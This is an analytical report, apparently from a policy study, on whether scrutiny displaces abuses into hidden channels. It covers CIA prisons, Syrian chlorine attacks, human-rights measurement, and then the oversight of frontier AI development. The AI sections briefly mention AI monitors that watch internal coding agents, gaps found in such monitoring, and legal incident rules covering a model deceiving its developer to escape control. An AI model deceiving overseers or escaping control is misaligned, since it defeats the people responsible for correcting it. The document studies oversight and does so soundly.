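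Moving abuses to another country depends on the host government's cooperation. A government can order its own police to stay silent, but it can only pay or persuade a foreign minister, who may face voters or prosecutors at home. The committee found that the CIA gave foreign officials millions of dollars in cash, and that the programme cost well over $300 million, excluding staff costs.

It is less clear that the CIA first put its prisons abroad because of scrutiny. It was not moving an abuse that critics had found on American soil. It also wanted to isolate its prisoners and feared losing control of them to the military or the FBI. The later moves are better evidence that scrutiny displaces abuse, because in each case the agency was reacting to a particular newspaper or court.

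### Chlorine instead of sarin

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare and destroy them. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, oversaw the removal of the declared stock, which was completed in June 2014.

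By then, Syrian doctors and activists were reporting that helicopters were dropping barrels of chlorine on rebel-held villages. Chlorine purifies water and has many industrial uses, so the convention does not include it in the schedules of chemicals that members must declare and open to routine inspection. Syria could therefore keep it legally, and an inspector who found a tank of it had not found a violation. Using chlorine to hurt people was still illegal, because the convention counts any toxic chemical as a weapon when somebody uses it as one.

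An OPCW fact-finding mission reported in September 2014, with high confidence, that attackers had repeatedly used chlorine in three villages that spring. Its mandate did not allow it to name the attacker. The UN Security Council created a joint body with the OPCW to do that, and in August 2016 the new body held the Syrian air force responsible for chlorine attacks on Talmenes in April 2014 and Sarmin in March 2015. Russia vetoed the renewal of that body's mandate in 2017. The OPCW then set up its own team, which in January 2023 found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018.

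For several years, foreign governments punished sarin attacks more harshly than chlorine attacks. The Security Council condemned the use of chlorine in March 2015 and threatened further measures, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in 2017. When Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the United States hit their airbase with missiles three days later. This difference fits the two-tactic model, in which uneven penalties make switching worthwhile.

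The timing has a simpler explanation, however. Syria had just given up most of its sarin, and chlorine is cheap and heavier than air, so it sinks into the cellars where people shelter from bombs. Commanders might have chosen it even if nobody had been watching. The attack on Khan Shaykhun also shows that the government kept or made some sarin and was prepared to use it when the risk of punishment was obvious. The convention seems to have made sarin scarce, which would push an army towards chlorine even if its commanders did not care about criticism.

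### What each move cost, and who found out

| Move | Cost to the abuser | How long it stayed hidden | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False registration to nearby areas, Ghana 2008 | Phone calls and transport | The total was visible at once, but not the movement | Researchers comparing areas chosen by lot |
| From vote fraud to pressure on media and state employees, Armenia 2007 | Months of effort and control of broadcasters | Much of it happened in public, but observers passed the election | Political scientists, years later |
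| Violence by militias, Kenya 1991–1993 | Arms, transport and lasting local conflict | Less than a year before a parliamentary committee named politicians | Kenyan MPs and rights groups |
| Prisoners to other countries, CIA 2002–2008 | More than $300 million, and dependence on foreign hosts | More than three years before the report on Eastern Europe | Journalists, then Senate staff |
| Sarin to chlorine, Syria from 2014 | Little money, but a less deadly weapon | Days for the attacks, over two years for official attribution | Doctors and residents, then the OPCW |

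The CIA's move was the most expensive of the four by governments and stayed hidden the longest. Syria's cost little and hid almost nothing except who was responsible. That was enough, because Russia could argue about responsibility in the Security Council long after nobody seriously doubted that the gas was chlorine. A move can be useful to a government without hiding an abuse completely, as long as it creates a doubt that lasts until the moment for punishment has passed.

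The people who first reported abuses were usually close to them. Doctors treated the victims in Syria, and journalists learned of the CIA's prisons from officials who knew about them. International bodies later supplied proof that the doctors and journalists could not provide alone. In Ghana, observers noticed the buses, but nobody there could have known how many of the passengers would have registered elsewhere if no observer had come. Ichino and Schündeln could estimate that number because they had registration figures for places that observers never visited, and because a lottery had decided which places observers would visit.

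The table also omits moves that nobody discovered, so it may overstate the costs of a typical successful move and understate how long it stays secret.

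## How can researchers tell a real switch from a change in reporting?

Well-hidden switches are largely missing from the data. Some apparent switches are only changes in reporting, because criticism often brings investigators who find more cases.

Suppose the police in a country make 50 people disappear each year and monitors learn of 20% of the cases, so they record 10. A UN resolution then attracts foreign reporters and a new team of lawyers, and monitors begin to learn of 40%, so they record 20. Disappearances appear to have doubled after the criticism, although the police have changed nothing.

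Researchers can also mistake a successful switch for reform. This could happen if monitors catch 80% of killings and 10% of disappearances, as in the two-tactic model, and a criticised government replaces most of its killings with disappearances.

| | Before criticism | After criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Killings committed | 50 | 10 |
| Killings recorded | 40 | 8 |
| Disappearances committed | 10 | 50 |
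| Disappearances recorded | 1 | 5 |
| Total committed | 60 | 60 |
| Total recorded | 41 | 13 |

The government has as many victims as before, but the recorded total falls by about two-thirds. The only sign of the switch is that recorded disappearances rise from one to five. Monitors would also have recorded five if the police had kept making 10 people disappear and the detection rate had risen to 50%. Someone who has only the recorded numbers can't tell which happened.

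### How monitors' reports become scores

Most comparisons across countries use scores instead of counts. CIRI's coders read the US State Department's and Amnesty's yearly reports on each country. They grade each of the four physical integrity violations 0 if it was frequent, 1 if there was some and 2 if the reports mention none. Where the two reports differ, Amnesty's takes precedence. The four grades add up to the terror score that Hafner-Burton used, except that on CIRI's own scale 8 is best and 0 is worst.

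A scale with only three grades can hide the effect of a change in reporting or exaggerate it. Suppose coders give the worst grade whenever the reports mention at least 50 cases. If a change in reporting raised recorded disappearances from 10 to 20, the score would stay the same, but if it raised them from 40 to 80, the country would move into the worst grade.

Criticism and scores may also come from the same source. Hafner-Burton, for example, relied on Amnesty for part of her measure of criticism and, through CIRI, for the scores. If Amnesty assigned two more researchers to a country, it would probably issue more press releases at once and a more detailed yearly report some months later. Criticism would rise and the scores would then worsen, even if the government's behavior hadn't changed. Using only the State Department's reports wouldn't fully solve this, because its staff and Amnesty's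 often rely on the same local groups.

The reports have changed a great deal. The State Department's section on torture in Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001, according to Fariss (2014), *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*. CIRI graded torture there as frequent in 1981, less than frequent in 1991 and frequent again in 2001. Guatemala's civil war ended in 1996, so it would be surprising if its police and soldiers had tortured more people in 2001 than in 1991. The longer report more likely explains the worse grade.

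### A standard that rises over time

Fariss argues that monitors have become stricter, looking harder for abuse, looking in more places and counting more acts as abuse. Amnesty began by campaigning for political prisoners, and it did not document Guatemala's disappearances until 1976, although state agents had been using them frequently since the 1960s. Anyone who relied on its reports would date the practice years too late. Courts have become stricter too. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said in *Selmouni v. France* that it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously called only inhuman and degrading treatment.

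Ann Marie Clark and Kathryn Sikkink had raised the same concern in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data* (2013). Fariss reports that they call it the "human rights information paradox", in which the world can appear to be getting worse as campaigners get better at collecting evidence. New communication technology adds to the effect. Political Science Now's *How do new technologies make tracking human rights over time more complicated?* describes research that found that reports by the State Department, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch had become more detailed as more information became available. More detail about working conditions, for example, does not mean that conditions have deteriorated.

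To correct for the rising standard, Fariss built a latent-variable model, which estimates something nobody can observe directly from several things that people can. Examiners do this when they infer a pupil's ability from questions of different difficulty. Here the hidden quantity is how well a government really respects physical integrity, and the questions are 13 indicators of abuse. The basic equation is

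P(y = k) = F(αₖ − βθ) − F(αₖ₋₁ − βθ),

where

- y is the grade a country receives on one indicator in one year, and k is a possible grade;
- θ is the government's true respect for physical integrity that year, with higher values meaning less abuse;
- β is how closely the indicator follows θ;
- αₖ is the cut point, or threshold, between grade k and the next grade up;
- F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability.

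For the worst grade, the second term is zero. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 1, θ is 0 and the lowest cut point is −1. The chance of the worst grade is then F(−1), or 27%. If monitors become stricter and the cut point rises to 1, the chance rises to F(1), or 73%, even though the government is no more abusive.

Fariss let the cut points change from year to year for the eight indicators that come from yearly human rights reports, but kept them fixed for the other five, which cover mass killings and political executions. Monitors never revise old yearly reports, whereas the researchers who list massacres correct their lists as new evidence appears. The lists can therefore serve as a fixed baseline for measuring changes in the reports.

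The correction changed the estimated long-run trend. With fixed cut points, average respect for physical integrity barely improved over several decades. With moving cut points, it declined from 1949 until the mid-1970s and then improved until 2010. The model with moving cut points also fits the data better, even on a measure that penalises its extra complexity.

Letting the cut points move also changed how countries that had joined the UN Convention against Torture compared with others. Their records were worse with fixed cut points and better with moving ones. The evidence that members had better records is weak (p = 0.098), but the evidence that the two estimates differ is much stronger (p = 0.004). Fariss does not claim that the treaty caused the improvement. But membership grew as monitors became stricter, so some of the evidence that treaties make governments behave worse may come from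 changes in reporting.

### What the corrected scores can't show

David Cingranelli, one of CIRI's creators, disputed the result in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (Cingranelli and Filippov 2018). He and Filippov objected that the model gives great weight to rare mass killings such as genocide and discounts more common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. In their online appendix, they replaced the grades for lesser abuses with random numbers and still got a similar improving trend. The improvement may therefore mainly be a decline in mass killings.

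Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, replied that his critics had examined how academics score the reports, while his argument concerns how monitors write them. An experiment by the Political Terror Scale team supports him. In 2016 its coders scored State Department reports on 2005, mixed in with current ones and with the dates removed. The team found no sign that they applied different standards from the coders who had scored the same reports ten years earlier. If the standard rose, it probably rose among the people who write the reports. The random-number test is harder to answer this way, because it concerns which indicators drive the trend.

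The model is even less suited to finding a switch. It assumes that a government has one underlying level of abuse and that killing, torture and disappearance are related only because each reflects that level. A government that kills less because it tortures more violates this assumption. Fariss also tried versions that relax the assumption, and the long-run improvement remained. But if governments worldwide had gradually replaced massacres with torture, the lists of mass killings would have got shorter while the grades for torture got worse, and the model would have attributed the worse grades to stricter monitors. The growth of the reports is good evidence that monitors did become stricter, but the model can't separate the effect of stricter monitoring from a real switch to torture.

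Monitors may also have become stricter about some abuses than others. Fariss found that the standard behind the CIRI grades rose for torture, killing and disappearance but not for political imprisonment. The Political Terror Scale team trained computer programs to predict grades from report text and found clear changes over time for torture and political imprisonment but little or none for killing and disappearance. If the team is right, a government that never changed its conduct could appear to be replacing killing with torture. DeMeritt and Conrad look for one abuse falling while another rises, so their method could count some of these cases as switches.

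### Who gets criticised, and what statistics can repair

Worse governments attract more criticism, but other factors also affect how much they receive. *The Politics of Naming and Shaming* (Park, 2015) begins with North Korea, where a South Korean research institute estimated that ten camps held about 200,000 political prisoners in 2000. Amnesty issued four reports and press releases about North Korea that year and sixty-seven about the United States, mainly on police brutality and a high-security prison in Colorado.

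Park analysed nearly 40,000 documents from more than 90 human rights organisations. Organisations that depended on local groups had far more information about countries with a strong civil society, and criticised them often and harshly. Those that dealt directly with governments paid more attention to the worst abusers but softened their criticism to keep their access. Which countries critics choose can therefore make criticism seem either harmless or harmful. If they choose countries with many lawyers and journalists, criticism will coincide with fairly good records.

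Researchers have three common statistical remedies, and each solves only part of the problem. One, a lag, relates this year's abuse to last year's criticism, so this year's abuse can't have caused the criticism. It doesn't help much if a government has been growing more violent for several years, because each year's criticism then comes just before a worse year. Governments may also act before anyone criticises them. Smidt, Perera and colleagues (2020) studied curbs on local rights groups in *Silencing Their Critics*. They warn that a government may impose curbs because it expects criticism, and that lagging the curbs doesn't necessarily remove the resulting bias.

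Country fixed effects compare each country only with its own record in other years, which removes lasting differences between countries, such as North Korea's secrecy. Year fixed effects remove changes that affect all countries equally, such as a worldwide tightening of Amnesty's standards. Neither removes a change in reporting within one country, such as when a lawyers' office opens there in the same year as a UN resolution.

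A strong instrument, or a lottery like the one for the Universal Periodic Review, avoids that problem. But even a perfect lottery doesn't remove the reporting effect if the criticism itself improves reporting. Schmidt found that people in a country under review search Google more for human rights topics, and rights groups submit reports for the review. If a review reduced torture by a fifth and also made monitors a quarter more likely to hear of each case, they would record as many cases as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Schmidt found that review left abuse unchanged, but better reporting could have hidden a small improvement.

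### Silencing the monitors

A government that attacks the monitors makes all its abuses harder to detect. Smidt and colleagues counted eleven types of restriction on rights groups and their staff, including bans, limits on foreign funding, surveillance, arrests and killings. For each of 159 countries from 1998 to 2007, they compared the number of types in use with the number of urgent appeals Amnesty issued.

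Appeals increased with the number of types of restriction up to six, then decreased. Smidt and colleagues estimate that a country going from none to six would draw at least 2.8 more appeals a year, and one going from six to ten at least 1.5 fewer. The average country drew 1.9 a year. Forty countries, including Algeria, Belarus, India and Turkey, had six or more types at some point. The increase seems to come from Amnesty defending its harassed partners, because a few restrictions did not lead to more local groups or more protests. The decrease is the more robust result, because it remained significant when the researchers measured criticism by news reports instead, and the increase did not.

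Egypt shows how the silencing can work. In 1998 the authorities detained the head of the Egyptian Organization for Human Rights (EOHR), which had campaigned against torture, and froze its assets. A 1999 law required all such groups to get permission for foreign funding. EOHR issued seventeen press statements in 1999, nine of them about grave abuses, and six in 2000, none of them about torture or other severe abuses. In 1998 and early 1999 Amnesty published several appeals with specific details of torture, but only one of its seven appeals on torture in 2000 and 2001 contained victims' testimony. Egypt's Islamist insurgency was also dying down, so the police may have tortured fewer people. But a drop in torture would not explain as easily why Amnesty had so little testimony about the cases it did report.

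Smidt and colleagues also had to account for governments that impose restrictions because they expect criticism. They used each country's restrictions from two and three years earlier as instruments for its current ones. This works only if governments don't plan that far ahead, which is plausible for arrests but less so for funding laws.

Reprisals are more selective, because they punish the people who have spoken to outsiders. The UN's special procedures are independent experts who accept complaints from anyone in any country and write to the government concerned. The letters later become public and normally name the alleged victims. Steinert and Smidt (2025), in *The Backlash Against Civil Society Participation in International Organizations*, tested whether these letters lead to reprisals, in three ways:

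- Across countries from 2011 to 2022, each extra letter to a government increased repression of civil society by 6.5% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much countries differ. It increased reprisals against people who had cooperated with UN human rights bodies by 24.3% of one.
- They contacted 485 organisations that letters to fifteen governments had named. Staff from 66 answered, and on the whole they reported that relations with their government had deteriorated.
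- Among 70 Indian organisations, press reports of repression against a group became more common after a letter had named it.

Steinert and Smidt used turnover among the UN experts as an instrument to separate cause from selection. New experts send fewer letters while they learn the job, for reasons unrelated to events in any one country. The harm occurred in both democracies and autocracies.

Reporting could bias each of these measures. UN staff are more likely to hear about a reprisal against someone they have already written about, and Indian journalists may pay more attention to a group once the UN has named it. The organisations that answered the survey rated past years from memory. But a flaw in Indian press coverage can't explain the survey answers, and agreement among three sources with different weaknesses is better evidence than any one of them. Schoner's finding that UN rulings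 slightly improve a government's overall record may still be right, since a government could treat most citizens a little better while punishing the few who complain.

Data on reprisals are probably thinnest where reprisals are most effective at deterring reports. ISHR (2021), a group that supports human rights defenders at the UN, notes "a striking lack of reporting" of cases from countries where civil society is closed or highly restricted. Someone who has seen a colleague arrested after writing to the UN may not report anything, leaving both the reprisal and the original abuse unrecorded.

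### Evidence that would show a real switch

To show a switch, researchers need counts that don't depend on how closely critics are watching. Hospitals and morgues can supply some, because staff record gunshot wounds whether or not Amnesty is monitoring the country. If a government had replaced killings with disappearances, morgues would receive fewer bodies with gunshot wounds after the criticism, while families would report more people missing. If only the reporting had changed, the monitors' figures would rise while the morgues' figures stayed much the same. Hospital records also have gaps, since police can threaten doctors and injured people may be afraid to seek treatment.

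Researchers can also plot disappearances by the day the person vanished instead of the day the family complained. New lawyers in a region will hear about old cases as well as recent ones, so some of the apparent rise after criticism will move back to earlier years. Recent cases will still be overrepresented, because families remember them better and are more likely to still be searching. Researchers can correct for this with evidence from graves if forensic teams can date the deaths.

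Two separate lists of victims can even give an estimate of the cases that neither contains. Suppose a church group has the names of 60 missing people, a hospital charity has 50, and 15 names are on both lists. The charity has found 15 of the church's 60, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of all cases, its 50 names imply a total of 200:

N = (60 × 50) / 15 = 200.

The two lists together contain only 95 names, so 105 people would be missing from both. The estimate depends on the lists being independent. If both groups get names from the same lawyer, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. Researchers who made such an estimate for each year could see whether disappearances had risen or monitors had only found more of them.

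Researchers would also need a separate source for each abuse. If one Amnesty researcher supplies the figures for both killings and disappearances, a change in what that person investigates can look like a change in what the government does. Morgue records for killings, families' lists for disappearances and medical examinations for torture would be much less likely to shift together because one person's focus changed.

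Truth commissions can bring much of this evidence together, usually after the government responsible has lost power and witnesses have less to fear. Researchers already use the commissions' findings to correct the lists of mass killings in Fariss's model. But commissions usually come too late to help the government's critics at the time, and the results of Schmidt's lottery suggest that governments under review become less willing to create them.

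## Which frontier AI work can outside reviewers see?

Outsiders have fewer ways to check an AI developer's account of its work than a government's account of a killing, because the developer writes most of the records itself. For a killing, they may find a morgue register that the police did not write. Outsiders learn most about a frontier model when it goes on sale, and much less about how the company made it, about models that never go on sale, and about how armies and intelligence agencies use frontier models.

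A model goes through several overlapping stages. During training, a developer runs thousands of computer chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. During testing, staff and sometimes outsiders measure what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer networks. During internal deployment, the developer uses the model within its own organisation, often to write code or help with research, even if it never releases the model. After release, customers can use a closed model through the developer's servers or download the weights of an open one. Government agencies may use either kind, sometimes on classified networks.

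Keeping work private at any of these stages is not a sign of wrongdoing. Most companies keep unfinished products to themselves, and AI developers did so before they had many critics.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to the text in the AGORA database of AI policies, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would describe which risks the company considered intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

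The pledge covers every stage, including risk assessment "as appropriate, before and during training", but its disclosure requirements are looser. A company need not publish anything that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, though it should share more with "trusted actors" such as its home government. The company must also explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess its models, so one that uses no outside assessors could comply by saying so. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses a question that the pledge leaves mostly to the companies.

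No inspector checks whether the signatories keep their word, so in practice researchers review them by reading what they publish. METR, a group that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with frameworks in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six signatories had published no framework, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, as having failed to honour the pledge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine developers, found that two of the eight, France's Mistral and China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had no framework in June 2026.

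Outside reviewers can easily see that a framework is missing, but they have much more trouble telling whether a company has followed one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave seven of twelve companies a score of zero for the role of internal audit, and concluded that discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify. If a company promises to run a test "where appropriate" and then skips it, an outsider can't show that it broke the promise. Outsiders can at least see when a company weakens a published commitment. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds, and anyone could discover this by comparing the old text with the new.

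### Training and testing

Outsiders seldom hear about a training run while it is under way. The main exception is the European Union, whose AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold, which can be before training ends. The notice shows that a large model is coming, but not how dangerous it will be.

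The EU's code of practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. But the Commission's AI Office receives the full report on a model only around the time of its release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta declined, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai took no public position.

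Outsiders get closest to an unreleased model during testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its testers included government institutes in the United States and Britain as well as METR and other private groups. Some could use a version of the model that had not learned to refuse harmful requests, which makes it easier to find out what the model can do. The two developers that reported the longest continuous access they gave testers both chose "more than two weeks", and the next option was more than three weeks.

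The testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from the period before release, and OpenAI has the final say on what goes into its own model reports. Google DeepMind has the same control over its reports. This need not distort the findings. METR stated that OpenAI's review of a report it published had not altered its conclusions. But readers of a company's report see only the results that the company agreed to print. The released model may also differ a little from the one tested. Google DeepMind acknowledged making very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing, but did not mention them in the model's summary report.

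The US government has been seeing more frontier AI models while telling the public less about them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, officials then told the department's testing unit to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed.

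### Models that only the developer uses

Developers use their models for months before customers can, according to Delaney and Acharya's *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition, and it planned not to release that model for months.

A more recent case is Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown security flaws in the major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, to the public in June 2026, and the Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds. Outsiders knew about the delay between Mythos and Fable 5 because Anthropic had described what Mythos could do. They know least about models that developers haven't mentioned. They can only estimate the usual delay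 before public release as "months", because it starts when staff begin using a model, and companies seldom announce that date.

The delay could also grow. Delaney and Acharya argue that a model good enough to speed up AI research is worth more to its owner as a private tool than as a product that competitors can also buy. Some models might then never be released, even though they would help build the ones that are.

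Outside testing is not always finished before a company starts using a model internally. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said outsiders had finished their safety tests only after the model had been deployed broadly within the company. Another developer's outside tests had been completed beforehand. OpenAI also had no written policy of telling any authority if a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk, even if it decided not to release the model. Under its policies, such a model could therefore remain known only to its staff. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, and Meta says it will give authorities summaries of its internal-use assessments "as appropriate".

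California has gone further than these voluntary policies. Since January 2026, its frontier AI law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state therefore gets some information about unreleased models, but only the developers' own conclusions. The EU's duties are tied to putting a model on the market, so it is unclear how far they apply to a model used only inside the company.

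Companies also monitor their own use of AI. OpenAI has described a system in which an AI model reads the work of the company's internal coding agents and flags suspicious actions. In October 2026, METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in one company's internal monitoring.

### The American early-access framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that lets the federal government examine AI models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified test of hacking ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order may not be interpreted as creating a compulsory licence.

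Critics doubt that companies are free to refuse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". The Commerce Department had already forced Fable 5 off the market, so a developer might cooperate to avoid the same treatment.

Officials finished the detailed framework by early August and kept it private. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible rather than early versions. If companies follow that advice, even the government will see little of training or of the first months of internal use. A September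 Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies in the discussions were essentially relying on memory, and that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before their release.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the nonprofit's lawsuit to obtain the text. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October, which listed 30 records, 60 pages in all, and released none of them. They include:

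- the seven-page framework, dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft order that discusses legal authority;
- 46 pages of correspondence telling AI companies which partners could have early access.

According to The Next Web, an official said in August that the tests and the threshold for covered models were classified but the framework was not. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," the official said. But in October the government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption in freedom of information law, which protects classified information. Either someone classified the framework in between or one of the two accounts was wrong. A court could still reject the government's grounds for withholding it.

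The secrecy also affects reviewers abroad. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) says it is unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a testing institute in London could lose access under a rule it has not read.

### Release and afterwards

Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it, and its developer usually publishes a report on its abilities and safety tests. Companies can also answer a questionnaire that the G7 countries launched in February 2025, which covers seven areas, including risk assessment and incident management. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers in full. Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had answered it. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three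 are based in G7 countries.

California's law and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, make part of this a legal duty. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But as *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out, the laws let companies decide what the frameworks contain and check their own compliance. California also lets companies black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish.

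The laws are more demanding about incidents. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, but only 24 hours in either state if lives are in imminent danger. Signatories of the European code have between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity. The two states define a critical incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape control can count without causing harm, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

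### Military and national security work

Most of these duties weaken or end when the customer is an army or an intelligence agency. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company operates them. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and to an army, the Act still covers its civilian use, but it does not cover a version built only for the army.

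The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence. Countries also need not apply the convention to work that protects their national security, but that work must still respect international law, including human rights, and their own democratic institutions. The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

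California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The Seoul commitments contain no military exemption, but companies can withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk.

This matters more than it did in 2024, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since dropped their bans on military uses and now seek defence work. Even the developer may not know what a military customer does with its model. Reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that a human had made the final decision. A reviewer with full access to Anthropic's offices might therefore not have learned how the system was used either.

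| Stage | Who outside the developer learns about it | What they learn | Pledge or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | European Commission | That a very large model exists or is coming | EU AI Act |
| Testing | Government institutes and private testers whom the developer invites | What the model can do, usually for a few weeks | Agreements with the developer |
| Internal deployment | California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of the developer's own risk assessments | SB 53 |
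| Last 30 days before wider access | US government | The model itself, if the developer agrees | Order of June 2026 |
| Release | The public, with a fuller report for the EU's AI Office | Safety frameworks, test results and G7 answers | Seoul commitments, EU code, G7 framework, SB 53 and, from 2027, RAISE |
| After an incident | State or EU authorities | What happened, within 24 hours to 15 days | SB 53, EU code and, from 2027, RAISE |
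| Military and intelligence use | The agency concerned | Whatever it records for itself | Mostly exempt |

### Secrecy and disclosure

Developers and governments have serious reasons for keeping some of this private, including the risk of theft. Delaney and Acharya argue that a foreign government would gain most by stealing the newest internal model, since a released one is already months old. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers designed their models. Every additional reviewer with access gives a thief another person to target. Governments as well as developers also have trade secrets to protect. The US government argued that its lists of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists.

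Disclosure could also help criminals. If officials published the tasks they use to test whether a model can attack a power grid, an attacker might learn which methods work. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that criticises the framework's secrecy, accepts that the government should keep such details classified.

Its objection is that nobody can tell whether a model was approved or refused because of its safety or because of whether its maker had allies in the White House. In September, AI policy advocates made a similar argument in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), while allowing that there may be good reasons to withhold parts of the framework. Delaney and Acharya want developers to tell the government more about their internal models and officials to test those models earlier. They point out that laboratories that handle dangerous germs get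 no exemption just because they have nothing to sell.

Some secrets are better justified than others. Publishing test questions could help an attacker, but publishing the rules on how long a review lasts or which officials take part probably would not. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason not to publish a training method, but a weaker reason to withhold it from an auditor bound to confidentiality. The risk of theft is harder to address because it grows with each person given access, however trustworthy. It is still a stronger argument against sharing copies of a model than against telling a regulator that the model exists.

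## Could criticism push AI work into military, classified or offshore channels?

Developers and governments would keep some AI work secret even if nobody criticised it, because rivals and thieves could use what they disclosed. The conjecture is that criticism adds to this secrecy. Set out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. Criticism of AI work is costly to the company or government responsible.
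2. A channel that outsiders see less of, such as a classified network or a data centre abroad, can do the same work.
3. Moving the work there is cheaper than reforming it or ignoring the criticism.
4. Reviewers cannot follow the work to its new channel.

If all four conditions hold, criticism should drive some AI work out of reviewers' sight. The evidence on repression can't show whether they hold for AI, because it concerns police and soldiers rather than software companies. AI's own short history offers some evidence, and much of the fiercest criticism of AI has been about military work.

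### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used software to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. Google joined as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, so few outsiders knew it was involved until the press reported it in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would let the contract lapse in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

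Criticism drove that decision, even though Google had expected the work to grow from $15 million a year to $250 million, according to internal emails that reporters obtained. The project continued without Google. Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and Amazon worked on it, and in 2024 the US Army agreed to pay Palantir up to $480 million for the system that grew out of it.

For the Pentagon this was a kind of displacement, since the same work went to a different contractor. The Army announced Palantir's contract, while Google's had become public only through leaks from employees who objected to it. But Palantir has always sold to intelligence agencies, and people who object to that are less likely to work there. The Pentagon probably chose its new contractors because it had to replace Google, not to prevent leaks. Even so, the change may have left fewer people on the project who would tell a reporter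 about it.

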